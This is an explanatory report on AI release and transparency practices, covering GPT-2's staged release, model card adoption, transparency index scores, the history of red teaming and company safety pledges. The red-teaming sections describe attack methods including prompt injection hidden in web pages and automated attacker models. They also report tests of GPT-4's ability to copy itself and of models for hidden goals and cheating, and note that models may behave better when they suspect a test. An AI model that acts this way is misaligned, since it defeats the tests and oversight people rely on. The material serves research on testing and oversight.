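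Both sides expected someone to rebuild GPT-2 soon. Howard estimated the price from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken 8 graphics processors a month to train. A model ten times larger would need 80 processors for a month, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each, for a total of roughly $50,000 and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while many of the people trying to defend against one could not. On the other hand, Howard compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it, thought a couple of months' warning was worth having, and ended undecided.

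### Rivals catch up

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost of computing at about $50,000, close to the earlier estimate. Google provided the computing. The team adapted code that another laboratory had published, and their copy performed similarly to the original on most tests. They argued that defenders needed such models to detect fake text, and that many others could replicate GPT-2 anyway.

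On 11 September Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Concerned about misuse, it had consulted the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group that was working with OpenAI on publication rules. Salesforce still released the full model at once, and said in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

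Other developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their fake-news model, Grover, in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Staged release spread a little, but it didn't become a norm, because a developer could skip it and still plausibly claim to be acting responsibly.

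Poor communication made matters worse. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they could seldom find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2. The Brown team had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with questions, without success.

### Why model cards were easier to copy

Both practices began with a protection that transition researchers call shielding. Eight of the nine people who proposed model cards were employed at Google, where they could work on documentation that no customer had ordered. GPT-2 was a research model, not a product, so OpenAI could hold it back without losing sales.

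Outside those protected settings, model cards were much easier to adopt than staged release. One team could download the template, fill it in and publish it without consulting a rival or changing a launch date. Staged release brought OpenAI months of criticism and required what Solaiman and colleagues describe as extensive negotiations with partners. A company with a product to sell would also have given up revenue by staging its release.

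The bigger difference between model cards and staged release is how much each depends on competitors. A card for a face detector helps the detector's buyers even if no other company publishes one, but withholding a model works only while nobody else releases a similar one. Once a rival does, people can misuse the rival's model instead, so the cautious developer keeps giving up the benefits of release while protecting hardly anyone.

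The problem grows with the number of capable developers, as does the risk that one of them misjudges a dangerous model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the most permissive group in effect decides for everyone whether a model is released. The delay still gave researchers about six months to study GPT-2 before anyone could download a model of its size, and it might have given them longer if the model had been harder to copy.

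### Access through a paid interface

OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access through an interface, first to selected users and soon for a fee. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received GPT-3's continuation, but never got a copy of the model. OpenAI had already given some of its GPT-2 partners similar access.

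The GPT-3 interface let OpenAI set terms of use, look for misuse and cut off customers who broke the terms. It could do none of this once people had downloaded GPT-2. Keeping GPT-3's parameters private also protected OpenAI's income, which removed the financial objection to caution and gave the company a reason to continue even if a rival published a similar model. In the terms of transition studies, controlling access now fitted the rules of the industry instead of challenging them.

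Such control lasts only while the parameters stay secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days.

With GPT-3, OpenAI also dropped the part of staged release that had answered some of its critics. It had widened access to GPT-2 until anyone could download and study the model. It gradually admitted more customers to GPT-3 but had no schedule for releasing the parameters, so most outside researchers could test the model's answers but not examine how it produced them. Planned steps towards wider access became prominent again in 2026, when governments backed them.

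Solaiman and colleagues warned in November 2019 that a public interface for producing text at scale would be a "substantial threat", because unskilled people could use it. Seven months later, OpenAI opened such an interface. OpenAI could monitor what its customers did, but outsiders had to trust the company's account of how well it did so.

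## Model cards become common while disclosure shrinks, 2020 to 2026

Model cards spread slowly while each developer had to find the template and decide to fill it in. They became common once the websites and software developers used to share models prompted them to add a card or wrote part of one automatically. By 2025, about two thirds of the models on the largest model-sharing site had one. That year, several of the biggest AI companies disclosed less about their main models than they had in 2024.

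### How Hugging Face made cards routine

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can upload an AI model for others to download. In 2025 it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). The card is the main text on each model's page, so a model uploaded without one has a nearly empty page.

The company also made cards easier to write. It published guidelines and an online form that people can fill in without knowing how to format a web page. Its AutoTrain tool, which trains a model for the user, also writes part of the card.

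Encryption spread across the web in a similar way. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and owners used to have to buy one, install it and renew it themselves. At the end of 2015 a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away, along with software that installs and renews them. About 40% of the pages people opened were encrypted then, and by 2020 about 80% were. Browsers helped by penalising unencrypted sites. In 2018 Google's Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

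The comparison does not hold for quality. A certificate encrypts traffic equally well whether or not the site's owner cares about privacy, but software can fill in a model card only with information already on record, such as the training settings. That record won't show which people the model works badly for unless somebody has tested for that.

A card might also benefit its writer by attracting users. Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?*, tested this in November 2022. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone:

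effect of a card = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one

The team added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by only 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. The experiment leaves it unclear whether a card attracts users, but it does show that a basic one takes little work to produce.

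### Two counts and an S-curve

Liang and colleagues found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face (42.8%) had model cards as of 1 October 2022. These models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a model with a card had on average about 13 times as many downloads as one without. Cards probably explain only a small part of this difference, since well-known developers attract users anyway and have more reason to document their work.

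*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from the same site, 67% of which had cards. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

New products and practices often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-adopters remain. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve:

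ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *rt*

Here *p* is the share of adopters, *t* is the number of years since the first count, *a* is the starting level and *r* is the yearly rate of increase. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when half have adopted, negative below that and positive above it. Log-odds turn the S-curve into a straight line, so two counts are enough to draw it.

In 2022 the log-odds were ln(0.428 / 0.572) = −0.29, and in the later count they were ln(0.670 / 0.330) = 0.71, an increase of 1.00. To get a yearly rate, we need the time between the counts. Laufer and colleagues give no date for theirs, but they published it in August 2025, and *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face* puts the site at just over 1.4 million models that March. If the second count took place around 1 June 2025, the gap is 2.67 years and

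*r* = 1.00 / 2.67 ≈ 0.375 per year.

To reach 90%, the log-odds would have to rise by 1.49 from their 2025 level, to ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. At 0.375 per year, this would take about four years, so 90% of models would have a card by the middle of 2029. Dating the second count to March or August 2025 gives late 2028 or late 2029, respectively.

This only illustrates the method. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the counts can't show whether adoption follows an S-curve. Hugging Face also grew about 25-fold between the two counts, so almost all the models in the second were uploaded after the first. If the models in the first count stayed on the site unchanged, about 68% of those uploaded later had a card. If new uploads stayed at that rate, the overall share would level off at 68% and never reach 90%.

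The forecast also gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use. Models with cards already accounted for more than 90% of downloads in 2022.

### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues used keywords to find out which sections each card contained. They also looked separately at the 100 most downloaded models with cards:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
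|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training was the only section that most cards included. Developers already have the training settings, and other developers need them to reuse the model. Writing about limitations takes more thought and may discourage users. The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2 percentage points a week, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling.

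Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and Hugging Face's training tools had written 542 of them. Without these tools, about 0.3% of cards would have covered the subject. The software could estimate a model's carbon emissions because it had run the training, but it couldn't fill in the limitations section the same way.

The evaluation sections of cards on Hugging Face also tended to give only overall figures, without the separate results for different groups of people that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

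Documentation gets shorter as developers build on one another's models. They often give an existing model extra training for a new task, and others then adapt the result. Laufer and colleagues traced these adaptations and found that an adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of adapted models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card that links to the original and describes what changed might be enough, but extra training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that neither card covers.

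*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's design and how its developers measured performance. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's inner workings. These figures look better than those from 2022, but the sample is small and the method is different, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

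The same 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. Hugging Face had got developers to put their cards in the same place, but not to answer the same questions in them. Someone reading one card can cope with this, but the inconsistency makes it hard for anyone to compare thousands of models or for a regulator to check them automatically.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

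The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main foundation model, a large, general-purpose model that others can build on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask each company the same 100 questions and award one point for each question on which the company discloses enough. The questions cover the data and computing power behind the model, the model itself, and its use after release.

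The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report. Most of the 17-point fall came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
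| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the 2025 average down by another eight or nine points. The remaining two or three points of the decline came from the absence of five companies that had scored well in 2024.

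Even the six-point fall isn't a reliable measure of growing secrecy, because the researchers also changed the questions. They kept nine unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. IBM and Writer nevertheless raised their scores, so a high score was still possible.

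Some companies disclosed less over time. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it wanted Llama 2 to avoid, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025. It also stopped saying how many chips it had used.

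Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. Its main model in 2024 was open-weight and its main model in 2025 was not, which lowered its score. It also declined to write a report for the researchers in 2025, so they compiled one from public sources. Reports compiled by the researchers score about half as high as those written by companies, partly because a company can use its own report to publish something new. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a change in who wrote the report can't explain its lower score.

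The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

A company can publish a model card and still score badly. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help sell a model, whereas publishing a risk may help somebody sue the company.

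Some companies still disclosed much more about their safety tests than about what went into their models. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for disclosing the computing power behind their models but 80% of the points for describing safeguards. Mamirov and colleagues found long sections on safety in both companies' system cards. OpenAI's included outside red teaming, and Anthropic's included tests for hidden goals and cheating by its models.

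How transparent a company looks therefore depends on which questions are asked. xAI tied for last place in the Index with 14 points out of 100, yet Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80%. They considered newer models and gave almost half the weight in their score to safety tests and critical risks. They used a majority vote of three language models to decide whether the documents covered each subject. This method measures how much a company has written about a subject, which can include many claims that outsiders have no way to check.

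Companies have several reasons to keep quiet about how they build models. Naming the sources of training data could help authors who are suing over copyright. Google told the researchers that details of its computing power could help competitors work out its methods. These concerns are serious but don't fully explain why companies differ in what they disclose, since IBM earned every available point for data and computing power.

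IBM's customers may be part of the explanation. Four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and two that mainly serve consumers averaged 22.5. This fits Tsoy's argument that a business has reason to care about flaws in a model its own customers will use. However, the groups are small, and all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which would have raised their scores anyway.

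The latest edition listed on the Index's website is from December 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in 2025 after an improvement in 2024. Neither report can show how new legal duties to publish have affected disclosure since then, though Wan and colleagues expected European rules to improve disclosure of training data.

### Flagship models with late or missing cards

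In 2025, developers released several important models before publishing documentation for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental and said that full documentation would come when the model was generally available. Critics complained that the card gave few details of the safety tests.

In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for releasing such a capable model without a card. xAI published one in August, about six weeks after the release.

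| Model | Release in 2025 | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | Card about three weeks late |
| Llama 4 | April | Card at launch, but no technical report |
| GPT-4.1 | April | No system card |
| Grok 4 | July | Card about six weeks late |

When a company publishes a model card late, early customers have to choose without the test results, and outsiders can't object until the model is already in use. The delay doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests.

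The reaction to these releases is some of the best evidence that model cards had become a norm among frontier developers. Most of the thousands of people who uploaded models to Hugging Face without a card drew no criticism, but journalists and rival researchers noticed within days when a leading company released a model without one. Google and OpenAI defended themselves by arguing that their releases were exceptions, rather than that developers of leading models had no need to publish cards.

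The norm was still weak. It had no agreed deadline, and a company could decide for itself whether a model was experimental or below the frontier. The only consequence xAI faced for its delay was bad publicity, and it is unknown whether that led xAI to publish the card sooner.

### What documentation changes inside companies

Readers can't tell from a published card whether anyone inside the company uses it. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found cases where documentation changed daily work and others where employees produced it mainly to satisfy a rule.

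Before about 2022, practitioners often did not keep proper records. In a field study that the review covers, Passi and Jackson found that teams had not recorded how they prepared their data or chose their measures of success. Their colleagues then struggled to interpret the test results or explain a model's output. Better records would help the engineers in such a team, whether or not they also helped the public.

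More recent studies describe companies that keep internal databases of problems users report after launch. These databases help other teams see how a system behaves in settings that the original tests didn't cover. Practitioners also document harmful outputs so that colleagues can use them in fairness tests. In another study, Madaio and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers rewrote fairness checklists to suit their products, then added them to the tools they already used. Earlier studies had found that people rarely used such checklists.

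In other companies, documentation stays separate from development. Different teams follow different standards, and it may be unclear who must keep a document up to date. Models can also change faster than their documentation. Suppose a team writes a card in March, retrains the model in April and adds a new safety filter in May. If nobody is responsible for updating the card, by June it may describe a version of the product that no longer exists.

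Many documents record only a finished model's outputs, although some of the most important choices come much earlier, when a team decides what problem to solve and which data to use. Several studies in the review call for companies to document these choices as well. An employee who has to explain a choice of data before training starts can still change it, but changing it when the launch material is due may mean training the model again.

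Performance targets for documentation can encourage box-ticking if a completed form is enough to meet them. The more promising examples have a reader who needs the information, such as an engineer investigating a failure or a customer. Two of the studies found that work on explaining models' decisions gained more support inside companies once customers asked for it.

Only nine of the 161 studies include participants from Asia, so this research provides little evidence about how documentation works inside companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models developers around the world download and adapt.

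## Red teaming moves from specialists to government policy, 2022 to 2026

A model card can include only the faults that somebody has looked for, and red teaming is one way to find them. Few AI researchers knew the term in early 2022, but President Biden defined it in an executive order in October 2023.

### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Later red teams also argued against their own side's plans. Israel set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after its analysts failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the American military created similar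 units after the attacks of September 2001.

In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified American computer systems the way an enemy would. Companies later hired specialists to attack their systems in the same way. A modern security red team may also send employees fake emails or try to talk its way into the building.

The owner of a computer network can say who may enter it and what each person may do there, so a tester who reads the payroll files without permission has clearly succeeded. But a language model has no agreed list of failures. It accepts any text, and the harm in a reply can depend on who asked and why, since an explanation of how a poison works could help a nurse or a murderer.

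Many more people could take part in red teaming once it moved to AI, because they could attack a model with ordinary words instead of code. A lawyer can notice invented laws that a programmer would miss. But Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies mostly test models they have already built and have dropped the older habit of questioning the plan itself.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that suggests what red teaming can miss. Developers built a model to decide which high-risk American patients should get extra care, and used each patient's past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had lower costs than others with equally serious conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, because a red team could have attacked the model for weeks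 and found that it predicted costs well.

AI and security specialists also learn little from each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a review which found that the two groups work mostly independently, with their own tools and conferences. The paper proposes treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, so that testers also examine the ordinary software around a model.

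### Two studies in 2022

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist messages. Its developers had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find such oversights without paying people to write every test. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had one language model write questions, gave them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a third model to flag offensive replies.

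The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 (3.7%) of the first 500,000 questions. Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model to provoke more failures. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it repeatedly exploited one weakness. The team therefore recommended automated testing to complement human testers, and warned that the model judging the replies could miss whole types of harm.

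For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. They made 38,961 attempts against models of three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures.

Models that Anthropic had trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. This result comes from harm scores that another model assigned, however, and the crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

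People also disagreed about what counted as success. Anthropic asked reviewers to rate 1,000 of the conversations again and measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If two people would agree half the time by chance, 0.49 means they agreed about 75% of the time. Two people checking whether a tester got into the payroll files would agree much more often.

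The crowdworkers also left gaps. The models had learned from computer code, but no crowdworker asked them to write malicious programs. About 50 people made some 80% of the attempts, and some reused a template to earn money faster. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". They published their data and asked other developers to help agree on how to red team and share the results. They also noted that most organisations had strong reasons to keep such results private.

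### Outside experts test GPT-4

For subjects such as chemistry, crowdworkers may not know whether a dangerous-sounding answer would work. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, when it finished training GPT-4, and eventually involved more than 50. Their fields included biological risks, computer security, law and education. They tested early versions of the model, and testing continued on new versions as OpenAI changed it.

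The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model probably couldn't yet do so.

The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges limits to OpenAI's expert red teaming. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought the way it found them favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. A footnote adds that OpenAI wanted clearer terms than "red teaming", partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept the term because its collaborators were already using it.

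### A public test at DEF CON

In August 2023 red teaming moved from private testing to a public event at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Three non-profit groups invited anyone who queued to attack eight language models, supplied by companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models in two and a half days.

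Participants chose from 21 challenges and submitted their successes for grading. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives the success rates for several of them:

| Goal of the challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Make it describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
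| Make it misstate American law | 435 | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Make it call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Make it excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Simple factual errors were the easiest to produce. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot accepted the false premise and praised Qatar's iron ore. Officials could recognize errors like this without understanding machine learning.

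The rates don't measure how often ordinary users would meet these failures, since people submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. Customers couldn't use the rates to choose a chatbot either, because the published conversations do not name the companies, according to part of the organisers' report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Leaving out the names spared any one company embarrassment. The models were also harder to compare because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete products with extra filters.

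The White House had announced the event in May and helped to design the challenges. Mislove (2023), a White House official, wrote in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event had "helped to create norms" for continuous testing by outsiders. That was premature if a norm requires that companies face criticism or penalties for skipping the practice. But the event gave companies a public precedent, a month after several of them had promised the White House outside security testing.

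### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The GPT-4 system card had quoted a very similar definition that covered flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system". The order left out plans and organisations, which military red teams had learned to question.

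The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red teaming. It also required companies building the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Companies kept red teaming, so by then the practice no longer depended on it. It is harder to know whether the order had made their testing more thorough.

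### Why red teaming spread so quickly

About twenty months passed between DeepMind's study and the executive order. By comparison, four years after Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, more than half of the models on Hugging Face still lacked them.

Red teaming looked familiar to technology companies because they already employed security staff and paid outsiders to attack their products. A manager could find people and a budget for it without creating a new department. Red teaming also produced examples, such as a chatbot praising Qatar's iron, that were easier to describe in a meeting than a table of error rates.

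Red teaming also left the release decision with the company. A red team reports problems, and managers decide which to fix and when to launch. Under staged release, by contrast, OpenAI had to hold back a finished model while rivals caught up. In Smith and Raven's terms, red teaming could fit the industry's existing rules.

Timing may explain as much as any of these. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and governments wanted something to ask of AI companies just as red teaming became available. In transition theory, Geels and Schot expect an innovation that is ready to spread to have a standard design, but red teaming had none. Its vagueness may even have helped, since a company could agree to do it without agreeing to any particular test.

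### Security theatre or useful evidence?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that mainly reassures people. They compared six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises had different aims, testers and time limits. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises with experts lasted six or seven months. Only three of the six led to public examples of the harmful behaviour testers found.

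Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, add that no amount of red teaming can guarantee safety. Even a simple computer program can have more possible paths than anyone could test, and a language model accepts far more varied input. They argue that red teaming still helped make companies' safety claims acceptable to the public.

People who work on standards have conceded part of this criticism. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that the definition was unclear, and NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI treats red teaming as one method alongside field tests and public consultation. Feffer and colleagues don't want companies to stop red teaming, because every exercise they examined exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions to answer for each exercise, such as which version the team tested,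 what it was looking for, what resources it had and who must fix the problems. The answers can't guarantee safety, but they would let readers see whether an exercise took an afternoon or six months.

A clean result can also support a limited claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how limited. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of test prompts, and that each prompt is an independent trial. The chance that *n* prompts reveal nothing is

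(1 − *p*)^*n*

To keep that chance below 5%, a tester needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) prompts. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | About 3 million |

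A test of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about common failures such as insults, but almost none about rare answers that could help somebody make a weapon, the kind of failure that worries governments most.

Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list, but a high success rate doesn't prove that they have. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model reduces the odds that the model is unsafe to (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one ninth, of what they were. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, the same failure reduces the odds only to two thirds. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a company publishes only an attack success rate.

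Even the measured success rate of an attack depends on which judge scores the answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automatic judges score the same 1,040 answers from two models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated the first model more vulnerable than the second, another rated it less vulnerable, and a human reviewer saw little difference. Much of the disagreement came from borderline cases, such as an obviously absurd story in reply to a request for fake news. The judges agreed on nearly nine answers in ten, but successful attacks were so rare that the disputed answers were enough to change the ranking.

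According to Kaur, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova and colleagues, concludes that published success rates rarely meet the conditions for a fair comparison. This matters for any regulator who hopes to compare companies.

### Automated attackers and government testers

The method DeepMind tried in 2022 is now part of how OpenAI trains its models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that learns to attack other models while those models learn to resist. It focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI devoted about as much computing power to GPT-Red as to some of its largest training runs of this type, and used the agent to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red teamers had.

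Wallace and colleagues still describe the problem as "far from solved". GPT-Red works towards goals that its developers set, such as making an agent leak private data. It can search for a known type of failure much faster than people can, but it doesn't determine which failures matter.

Microsoft's experience supports testing more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes attacks on whole products, including the software around the model. This approach answers some of the criticism from Majumdar and colleagues, although it is late to question the plan for a product once the product is finished.

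Governments now test models too. In late 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using access the companies gave voluntarily. In 2025 the British institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, and participants successfully attacked every model many times. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports attack success rates between 1.5% and 6.7%, with little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

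Singapore's government has used red teaming to look for failures that English-speaking testers may miss. In its first exercise, launched in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tested whether AI applications leaked data.

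The DEF CON exercise also became more methodical. In 2024 participants examined a single model with software from the British institute. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that they had to find flaws the model card didn't mention, so they had a reason to check the card, which readers usually lack.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a newer difficulty for all these testers. During Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, it may give thousands of safe answers for that one reason. Kaur's formula assumes independent trials, so the figures in the table would then be too optimistic. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't easily confirm that a model has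 mistaken them for real use.

### Existence, execution and decisions

Frontier developers routinely describe red teaming in their system cards, so outsiders can easily tell that it happens. They have much more trouble judging whether a company carries it out in full. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had a complete account of its costs, and a company can truthfully report "red teaming" whether the work took a few days or several months.

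Red teaming has clearly affected companies' decisions about their models, unlike a document that nobody inside the company uses. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' attacks to train safer versions, and OpenAI changed GPT-4 in response to its experts' findings.

There is much less evidence that red teaming changes releases. All six exercises found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Fixing a problem may often be the better response, but the companies seldom published enough for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend stopping a launch because its employer wants to release the product. An outside team may be more willing to recommend it, but usually has no power to stop the launch. Governments took a larger part in that decision only in 2026, through reviews before release.

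## Company pledges and frontier safety policies, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order on AI, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including one to red-team their models. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy that September, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. Governments helped spread both kinds of promise by persuading many companies to make them at the same time. Neither kind carried a penalty for breaking it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened some of their promises.

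### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines what the companies agreed to and whether they did it.

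The companies agreed to have employees and outsiders red-team their models, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publicly report their models' abilities and limits. Finally, they promised to research social risks and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

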